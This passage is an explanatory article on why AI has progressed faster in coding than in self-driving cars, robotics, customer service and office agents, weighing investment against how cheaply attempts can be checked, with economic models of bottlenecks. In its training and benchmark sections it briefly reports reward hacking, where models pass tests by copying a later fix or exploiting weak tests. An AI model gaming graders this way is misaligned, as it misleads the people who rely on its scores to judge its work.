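# Where heavy investment has not bought matching AI progress: self-driving cars, general-purpose robots, customer service and company AI agents

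## Two explanations for why AI is better at some work than at other work

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved much faster at some kinds of paid work than at others. The standard example of fast progress is computer programming, where some experienced programmers now hand whole features to a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and seldom correct the result. Progress has been slower in driving cars, handling objects, resolving customers' complaints and running office tasks from start to finish, even though many companies have spent large sums trying to automate this work.

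People who follow the field give two main explanations for why AI is better at some work than at other work. The spending explanation is that AI becomes good at a task when customers will pay for it and developers therefore spend on it. The practice explanation is that AI becomes good at a task when a system can make many cheap attempts at it and each attempt can be checked quickly. If the spending explanation is right, a big enough budget should bring AI in any field up to the level it has reached in software. If the practice explanation is right, a budget helps only as far as it buys attempts and checks, which may be very hard to buy for some tasks.

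Demand here means what customers would pay to have a machine do a task, whether or not any machine can do it. Investment means money already spent on making AI able to do the task, so company valuations and market forecasts don't count. Demand can exist for a long time without investment. For example, households would presumably have paid for a robot that cooks and cleans long before any company spent much on building one.

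### The spending explanation

AI companies have limited staff and computing power, and they tend to put both where they expect revenue. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would close its video-generation app, Sora, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

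Some of that money goes to training material for the models. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They describe a market in ready-made practice tasks, which usually sell for $200 to $2,000 each. One supplier told them that developers go by "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which combines the two explanations.

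Demand may also make AI better at a task without anyone planning it. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, presents an economic model in which ordinary business produces training data as a by-product. As a machine does more of a task, it generates more data that can be used to improve it, and the improved machine then does more of the work. The paper is theoretical, so it shows how this loop could work but not how strong it is in practice.

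A developer's attention is sometimes enough to make AI better at a task, even when few customers are asking for it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's Autopilot, gives chess as an example. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to someone at the company adding a large amount of chess data to the training material. He is speaking from memory, but if he is right, the example supports the part of the spending explanation that concerns developers. It offers little evidence about the part that concerns customers.

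All evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because progress itself attracts investment. Barber and Denain say developers keep buying coding tasks because the market is huge and because training on such tasks has already worked. AI is good at software and developers spend heavily on it, but we cannot tell from this which came first.

### Learning from examples and learning from trials

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training changes the weights little by little to make the outputs better. Developers have two main ways to define "better".

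One way to train a model is to show it examples. Developers collect records of people doing the task (written text, finished programs, recordings of a person steering a robot) and adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce what the records contain. Researchers call this imitation learning, and language models get most of their general knowledge this way, from enormous amounts of text. It needs good records but no check on the model's own attempts, and Barber and Denain report that a single good record of a solved task is enough to train on. Developers therefore use it when good records are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. Its drawbacks are that somebody has to make the records and that the model learns to do what the people in them did. The AI researcher Jason Wei adds in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that a model's strengths differ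 from a person's, so copying people makes poor use of the model's strengths.

The other way is to let the model learn from trials, which is called reinforcement learning. A trial is one attempt at a task, from which a system can learn or by which someone can judge it. A verifier is any procedure, automatic or human, that determines whether the attempt succeeded. Developers give the model a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents. The model attempts the task many times, and the attempts differ because each step is partly random. The verifier scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and repeats the process with another task.

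A model can't learn from its own attempts when they all get the same score, because the training program can't tell good attempts from bad ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. A model that always fails therefore has to start another way. Wei describes the usual order as imitation until the model succeeds some of the time, then learning from its own attempts. The model can then become better than the people it copied. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) point out in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that its skill need not level off at that of the best workers when a verifier supplies the rewards.

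Software suits this method unusually well because programmers were writing verifiers long before anyone wanted to train AI on them. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run a larger program and check that it does what it should. Barber and Denain describe a typical training task in which the model gets a copy of a software project with a fault that makes some of the tests fail. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests again to see if they pass, so nobody has to read the code. The computer can then reset the project and repeat the task, or run many copies at once.

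Even in software, verifiers take work, because tests cover only what their writers thought of. A model can also score well without doing the task, for instance by finding the finished repair in a later version of the project that the task's designers forgot to remove. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality in a training task.

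### The practice explanation

The best-known statement of the practice explanation is the "verifier's law" that Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, put forward in July 2025. The ease of training AI on a task, he writes, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". His starting point is that doing a thing and checking it can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes a minute to invent and years to test. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to check:

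1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check matches the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, where a bare pass or fail would give less to learn from.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) has a shorter list. It says an AI can "practice" a task to the extent that the environment is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make a great many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Wei's five conditions all concern checking the result, while two of Karpathy's, resettable and efficient, concern the attempt itself. The difference matters for physical work. A person can see at a glance whether a robot has folded a shirt, but each attempt takes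 a robot, a shirt and time, and somebody has to crumple the shirt again afterwards.

When a task doesn't meet these conditions, Karpathy thinks a model has to learn it by imitation, which he considers a weaker method, or developers have to hope that what the model learned elsewhere will carry over. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that depend on real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

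Wei's main evidence for his law is that AI has now solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly measured the tasks on which his law predicts success, and have much less evidence about the others. His use of "proportional" is also loose, since he gives no unit for measuring how verifiable a task is.

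Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink took 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, a database of what American workers do in each occupation, and had a language model score each one on eight features that affect how feasible it would be to train AI on it by trial and reward. These include how one could verify the result, how easily one could simulate the setting and how quickly feedback arrives. On a scale of 0 to 100, computing and mathematical occupations scored highest, averaging 56, and construction scored lowest, at about 8. Two other language models gave very similar rankings.

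The index estimates how trainable each task should be. The study does not compare these scores with how well any AI system performs, so it describes the practice explanation in detail without testing it. About 44% of the tasks scored zero because they need a body and the index covers only training that happens inside software, so a dishwasher's zero is not evidence about what robots can learn. The study also found no clear link between an occupation's average salary and its score after allowing for seniority. Salary is a crude measure of demand because it leaves out how many people do the job. Still, the result suggests that the work employers pay most for is often not the work that is easiest to practise, so the spending and practice explanations can give different predictions.

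Few people rely on either explanation alone. Karpathy said in 2026 that what models are good at depends on some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and he thought there were probably many tasks that AI could easily practise but that developers had passed over because they were not valuable enough. The written summary he posted with the talk, which he had an AI model draft, instead multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Neither version is based on measurements. If the factors add up, enough money can make up for poor checking, but if they multiply, a task that is nearly impossible to check stays out of reach at any budget. Checking is then the binding constraint, meaning the input in shortest supply.

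Money can also pay for better checking. Wei observes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make a tedious check quick, and Karpathy thinks almost everything can become verifiable to some extent. On this view, the useful question about a field is how much a good verifier and many trials would cost.

Programming offers a suggestive comparison. Karpathy complains that models write code that works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He suspects this is because training rewards code that runs and has no good reward for code that is well made. Both qualities have much the same customers and budgets, but the one that tests can measure has improved faster. This is one programmer's impression, and he adds that nothing fundamental stands in the way and AI developers just haven't done it yet, which is also consistent with the spending explanation.

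### Four fields where customers were willing to pay

Software can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because it has had strong demand, heavy investment, cheap trials and existing ways to check results. A better test needs fields that had strong demand and heavy investment, but where trials were expensive or results were hard to check.

Self-driving cars are the longest-running of these efforts. Taxi and freight companies pay a driver for every vehicle on the road, so driverless vehicles would have an obvious market. Driving also has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause failures, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

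General-purpose robots are machines that could do many different physical jobs in homes, warehouses and factories, unlike industrial robots that repeat one movement. Employers and households already pay people to do all of these jobs.

Customer service staff answer questions, arrange refunds and deal with complaints by phone or in writing. Companies employ large numbers of people to do this work. Because it is mostly conversation, it looked like a natural use for language models.

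Company AI agents are the newest of the four. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions in software, while a chatbot only answers questions. A company might want an agent to file expense reports or keep customer records up to date. Barber and Denain found that training tasks of this sort were a major area of growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the institute tried leading models on its own real tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

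If spending were enough, AI should have improved in these fields as investment grew, much as it did in software. A shortfall would be evidence against the spending explanation, but not decisive evidence, because a field may lag if its budget was smaller or serious work on it began later. The date of the comparison matters too, because several of these fields moved faster in 2025 and 2026 than before. Progress may also depend on how much each attempt costs. Cars and robots act in the physical world, where a trial requires a real machine and can do real damage. Customer service and office work happen largely on computers, where an attempt should cost about as little as in programming, so if they have lagged too, the cost of attempts cannot be the whole reason.

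## What proportional progress means and how to measure it

AI has progressed in proportion to investment in two fields if the same amount of money has bought the same amount of progress in each. If P is the progress in a field over some period and I is the investment in it, fields A and B have progressed in proportion when

P(A) / I(A) = P(B) / I(B)

The claim that robots have lagged behind software, given what companies spent on them, means that robots have a lower ratio of progress to money. Nobody can calculate these ratios exactly, because "progress" and "money" each have at least four meanings, and a field can look fast by one meaning and slow by another.

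### Four measures of progress

Someone who says that AI has become good at a task may be talking about any of these:

- Skill is how often a system succeeds at a task under test conditions.
- Reliability is how consistently it succeeds over many repetitions in real conditions.
- Deployment is how much real work it does for paying users.
- Economic return is the measurable gain in profit or output to whoever uses it.

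An AI agent can be skilled but unreliable, because real work involves repetition. If an agent completes 90% of its test tasks and its failures are independent of one another, its chance of completing ten tasks in a row is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the two separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, and ran every task five times. If a model solves a task in a share p of its runs, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the model solves it every time or fails it every time, but only 0.36 if the model solves it in four runs out of five. They combined this with other scores, such as how well a model handled reworded instructions and how accurately it judged its own chance of success.

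Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their combined reliability score rose only a little. It improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely on general research tasks. Neither test involves programming, and both are simulations, so they only approximate reliability in real conditions. Most of the models already scored near the maximum on some parts of the measure, such as coping with faulty tools, which left the combined score less room to rise.

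Wide deployment doesn't require high reliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that many programmers adopted AI coding assistants despite their unreliability, because a person checks the code before it takes effect. Usually nobody checks a customer service chatbot's replies, so the same failure rate does more damage. Self-driving cars now carry passengers at scale in the United States and China, but only in favourable conditions, according to a summary of Stanford University's AI Index by UNU, the United Nations University. Whether the field looks successful or unfinished could therefore depend on whether progress is measured by deployment or by the ability to drive anywhere.

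### Skill in coding

Coding is the natural field to compare the others with. The best-known measure of coding skill is SWE-bench, published in October 2023. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). As in the training tasks that Barber and Denain describe, the model edits the faulty code and a grader runs tests on the result. The model doesn't see the tests beforehand. At first the best model solved 1.96% of the problems.

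In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked for fairness. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using the test and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The 1.96% and 80.9% scores come from different sets of problems, so some of the rise reflects the removal of unfair ones.

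OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not given in the problem. In one case, a correct repair would fail unless it named a function "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the problem. Other tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the set. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore hardly score above about 84%, and the best score was already close to that. But the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or specific details of the problem, for some tasks. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the score was hard to interpret. Epoch AI had earlier been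 confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but it now rates the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, models must have passed some of the broken tasks to reach 80.3%, which was possible because some of the tests accepted incomplete work.

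The people who maintain a program may also reject AI-written code that passes its automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written repairs. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, which the projects had merged years before, so METR adjusted its figures for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, the models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic tests.

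METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. AI models have clearly become much better at coding since 2023, but none of these tests reliably measures how much.

### Deployment and economic return in coding

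Some companies use AI heavily for coding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. By April 2026 the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

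The AI tools caused only part of this increase. To estimate their effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods, which average over the whole period after a developer starts, gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result was clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company set no limit on AI use and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

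The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though slower damage could still appear later. AI reviewers may not solve the problem elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and its results did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the extra load that AI-written code creates.

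Pull requests are still an intermediate product, since customers pay for working software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output past that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone on a task.

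With all three in use, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code ("commits"), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, meaning versions for people to use. The drop is even steeper from lines of code to releases. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether anyone used the new software. Apple's App Store was receiving about 100,000 new apps a month by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before 2025. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether people had not found them.

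Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that each stage of software production needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means the two must come in fixed proportions, as with cars and steering wheels, and a high value means that either will do. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25. Putting their figures into the standard formula for this type of model gives

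Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the stage before, H is the human effort at the current stage and Y is the current stage's output, all measured relative to their levels before AI. If H stays at 1, doubling X raises Y by about 43%. Multiplying X by ten raises Y by about 59%, and even an unlimited amount of X would raise it by no more than that. The loss repeats at every stage between writing code and publishing it.

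The researchers call their model highly stylised and fitted it only to the results for autocomplete. The newer agents did better than it predicted at several stages, probably because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The gap between code written and software released may therefore narrow. The study covers public projects, not software that companies build for internal use. Counting releases also misses any improvement in what each release contains.

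An earlier result is consistent with this. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions (small units of code) that American programmers produce, and that this had raised their quarterly output of code by 3.6%.

The evidence on coding therefore gives a different verdict for each measure:

| Measure | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
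| Skill | Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though about 30% of its tasks are broken | OpenAI |
| Reliability | Small gains in 24 months, measured on tasks other than coding | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Deployment | AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at one company by April 2026 | He and colleagues |
| Economic return | Releases rose by 30%, and total use of new apps did not rise | Demirer and colleagues |

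Judged by final output, coding looks disproportionate too, with a huge increase in code but only a modest increase in finished software. A comparison between coding and self-driving cars therefore has to use the same measure for both. Comparing coding's test scores with a self-driving car company's profits would be a misleading way to conclude that cars have lagged.

### Four measures of money

Figures for the money in a field can refer to a company's valuation, the capital it has raised, the capital it has spent, or the part of that spending that went to learning. Valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth. Only spending on learning is investment as defined earlier, and it covers data, practice tasks, trials, research staff and computing power for training. The rest of a company's spending goes to things like vehicles, factories and sales staff.

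Suppose a robotaxi company sells a tenth of its shares for $1 billion, which values it at $10 billion. Over the next two years it spends $600 million, including $250 million on improving the driving software and the rest on cars, depots and marketing. Somebody could describe the investment in this company as $10 billion, $1 billion, $600 million or $250 million, and the largest figure is forty times the smallest.

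Published totals for the whole industry have the same problem. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which compiles the AI Index, reports that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, to $581.7 billion. That total includes mergers, acquisitions and purchases of minority stakes, according to Digital Applied (2026), a firm that publishes guides to AI. Private investment alone was $344.7 billion. When one company buys another, the money goes to the seller's shareholders and doesn't in itself pay for any training. Neither total measures how much companies spent on learning.

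Even with a company's full accounts, it would be hard to separate the money spent on improving the AI from the rest. A robotaxi carrying a paying passenger also records data that can improve the software, so its cost belongs partly to the taxi service and partly to development. In software, practice tasks are priced separately. Barber and Denain reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. That excludes the cost of computing power for training, which developers seldom break down by field.

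Customers' spending on AI is different again, because it pays for using a system, not improving it. He et al. have an unusually clear record of this spending at their own company, where the monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20-fold. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the spending on each one grew more than tenfold. Some of this reflects a low starting point, since the company had only just introduced the tool, and $856 a month is still small compared with a programmer's salary. But even in coding, AI's most successful field, output did not rise in proportion to what users spent.

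### Comparing fields without an exact ratio

Calculating a ratio is difficult mainly because fields share costs. A developer trains one general language model and then sells it for coding, customer service and office work. If we charge the whole cost of training to coding, customer service seems to have made its progress almost for free. If we divide the cost equally, coding looks much more efficient. No division is correct, because none of these uses could exist without the model. Spending by companies that build cars or robots is easier to separate, although they too may start from a general model that someone else paid for.

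Tests also limit how much progress they can measure. Once models approached the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified, further spending could produce almost no measured progress, however much the models improved. A field with a new and difficult test will therefore seem to respond to money better than a field with an old one. Comparison is harder still because fields use different units, and there is no way to convert percentage points on a coding test into miles driven without a crash.

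Some comparisons are still possible. If one field received more money than another and made less progress on the same measure over the same period, we can tell that its ratio of progress to money is lower without exact figures or a common unit for the two. The spending gap must be large enough to remain under any reasonable way of dividing the shared costs. If a field received less money and also made less progress, we can't tell from this whether its ratio is lower.

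The same measure can make the gap between fields look surprisingly small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the productivity gains found in studies at 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, which is less than twice as much. These figures mostly measure AI helping a worker, so they are weak evidence of how often AI can do either job alone. They also probably understate what newer tools can do, since Demirer and colleagues note that most published estimates come from early autocomplete tools and chatbots.

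We can also compare a field with its own past. If spending on learning grew several times over and skill or reliability hardly changed, something other than money was probably holding the field back, at least during those years. This comparison doesn't require a unit that fits different fields, but the result depends heavily on the dates chosen, because progress may come years after the spending behind it.

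## When more money stops helping: binding constraints

When spending on a field grows several times over but progress hardly speeds up, one possible reason is a binding constraint. This means that something the work depends on, such as computing power, engineers, data or permission to operate, is so scarce that adding more of the other inputs does little to raise output.

More precisely, the binding constraint is the input that raises output most when it alone increases by 1%. If 1% more computing power raises output by 0.01%, while 1% more test results raise it by 0.99%, test results are the binding constraint. Which input binds depends on how much of each a company already has, so it can change from one year to the next. Economists who advise poor countries use the same idea. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik describes a method he devised with two colleagues, which assumes that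 some constraints bind more than others and looks for the most serious one.

### Difficulty, diminishing returns and delay

Three other things can make money look ineffective, and each calls for a different response.

A difficult task takes a lot of every input. Suppose one field needs $50 million to reach some standard and another needs $5 billion, but doubling the budget doubles progress in both. The second field is harder, but no constraint prevents more money from producing more progress.

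Diminishing returns mean that each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before. Nearly every activity has them, and they don't imply a ceiling. If progress grows with the square root of spending, a hundred times the money buys ten times the progress, and a large enough budget can reach any target. A binding constraint is worse because spending more on the plentiful inputs only brings progress closer to a fixed limit, while a little more of the scarce input would help a lot.

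With a delay, the money still produces results, but later. A company that triples its training budget in January may see no results until December, and before then it looks from outside just like a company that is stuck.

### A formula with a ceiling

The formula from Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers, in which unlimited code raised the next stage's output by only 59%, belongs to a family that economists call production functions with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With two inputs, the general form is

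Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × T^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbols have these meanings here:

- Y is output, in this case the progress a company makes on a task.
- K is the amount of compute (computing power) and engineers.
- T is the number of informative trials, meaning those with a result that somebody can check.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of K relative to T.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between K and T.

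σ measures how strongly buyers respond to changes in relative prices. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to trials. If σ is 1, companies use four times as much compute per trial. If σ is 0.5, they use only twice as much, because extra compute is of little use without more trials. Farboodi and colleagues use the same formula and call inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

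Now set σ to 0.5 and a to one half. Then r is −1 and the formula shrinks to

Y = 2KT/(K + T)

With T held at 1, Y is 1 when K is 1, 1.82 when K is 10, and only 1.98 when K is 100. Y can never pass 2, whatever the company spends on compute and engineers. But if K is 10 and the company doubles its trials, raising T from 1 to 2, Y rises from 1.82 to 3.33, which no increase in K alone could have achieved.

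The ceiling depends on σ. This table keeps T at 1 and a at one half:

| σ | Y when K = 1 | Y when K = 10 | Y when K = 100 | Highest possible Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the inputs must come in fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| Infinite (either input will do) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

The row for σ = 1 shows ordinary diminishing returns. K has to grow a hundredfold to raise Y tenfold, but Y keeps growing. Y has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. The value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate for cars, robots or office work.

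### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl found the same kind of ceiling inside a computer when he responded to people who expected the next advances to come from joining many processors together (Amdahl, 1967). He observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were "housekeeping", such as organising data, and that these apparently had to run one after another. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of one that did everything in sequence. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

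Amdahl's paper has no equation. The usual one appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*:

Speedup = 1/(s + p/N)

Here s is the share of the original running time spent on work that must be done in sequence, p is the rest and N is the number of processors. If s is one half, the speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/N), which equals 2KT/(K + T) with K = N and T = 1. So the example above also describes a team that spends half of each development cycle computing and half waiting for trial results. If computing becomes a hundred times faster, the team finishes its cycles 1.98 times as fast.

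Gustafson thought people were misusing Amdahl's law. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three scientific programs, with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, on 1,024 processors. The law predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported 1,016 to 1,021 because they measured speedup on problems that grew with the number of processors. Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size, whereas people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem, such as a finer simulation. The parallel work then grows while the sequential work hardly does, so the sequential share shrinks.

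How far this objection applies to AI depends on whether a larger project needs more of the scarce input. If a robotaxi company needs one permit for a city, the wait is the same for ten cars or a thousand, so a larger fleet gets more use out of the same permit. But a larger project doesn't help if a person has to check every result, because the checking grows as fast as the work.

### The O-ring model

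In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather made some of its O-rings, which are seals, malfunction. Thousands of other components had not failed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this pattern. Each task has a quality q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after a worker has done that task. If the amount of capital stays fixed, the value of the product is

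Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks and B is the value when every task goes perfectly. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for the lack of one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

Suppose a product needs two tasks, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, and B is 1. The product is worth 0.45. Perfecting the better task raises this to 0.5, and no further gain is possible there because quality can't exceed 1. Improving the weaker task from 0.5 to 0.6 instead raises the product's value from 0.45 to 0.54. The task with the lowest quality has the most room for improvement. In this model, work on the stronger task also makes later improvements to the weaker one more valuable. Raising the weaker task from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.09 while the other is at 0.9, and 0.1 once the other is perfect.

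In one variant, workers do the tasks in sequence and can spot mistakes before anyone does more work on a spoiled item. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistant's work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. Checks between stages save effort only where someone can recognise a mistake, which matters for AI agents that carry out long sequences of steps.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Under Amdahl's formula, a worker whose job is 90% automated can produce at most ten times as much.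 In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker also gets better at the remaining 10%, and that work can become better paid because everything else depends on it.

In the model, the benefit of automating one task depends on which others a company has already automated, so companies may have to adopt several machines together or none. Deployment can therefore stay flat for years while machines steadily improve, and then jump. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also find that the gains depend on where the automatable steps are. If the steps are adjacent, a company can hand the whole run to AI, sometimes including a step that people do better. They find that AI does more of the work where such steps cluster, which is consistent with their model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

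One reader of Gans's essay objected that it treats tasks as fixed, countable units, although its own examples imply that employers decide where one task ends and another begins. Gans does accept that companies will redesign jobs around AI. A task may therefore look like a bottleneck only because of how a company has divided the work, and the company can sometimes remove the bottleneck by dividing the work differently.

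### Weak links, and whether they stay weak

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the CES formula to the whole economy, with many tasks instead of two inputs. It calls tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because one scarce task then limits output even with an infinite amount of every other task. The paper sets σ at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily machines replace workers overall mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the paper treats these as upper bounds for σ because they include companies' ability to switch whole tasks from people to machines.

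They also point to computers' falling share of income. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When σ is below 1, an input's share of income falls as it becomes more plentiful. The figures fit that prediction, although one input's history can't establish the value of σ for AI.

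In their simulations, if AI follows historical patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had already taken over. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains must wait until machines do the vast majority of the weak links.

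Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because he thinks automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give weak links.

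Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from giving machines tasks that people used to do. This changed which input was scarce, so it matters how long a constraint lasts.

A simulator could do the same for informative trials. Suppose each unit of K also produces simulated trials worth a tenth of a unit of real ones, so that T = 1 + 0.1K. With K at 10, Y is 3.33 instead of 1.82. With K at 100, it is 19.8 instead of 1.98, and it keeps growing with K. These figures ignore the compute the simulator uses, which would lower them but not bring back the ceiling. The benefit therefore depends on whether a simulated trial is worth a tenth of a real one or almost nothing.

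Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) similarly distinguishes physical tasks that would take a great deal of compute to automate from those that no amount of compute can automate. People keep doing the first kind only while compute is limited. If compute is unlimited, they keep doing only tasks of the second kind that the economy can't grow without. The two kinds look alike at today's budgets but lead to different forecasts.

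### Sorting constraints by what money can do about them

A shortage of informative trials can have several causes, and extra money has a different effect on each.

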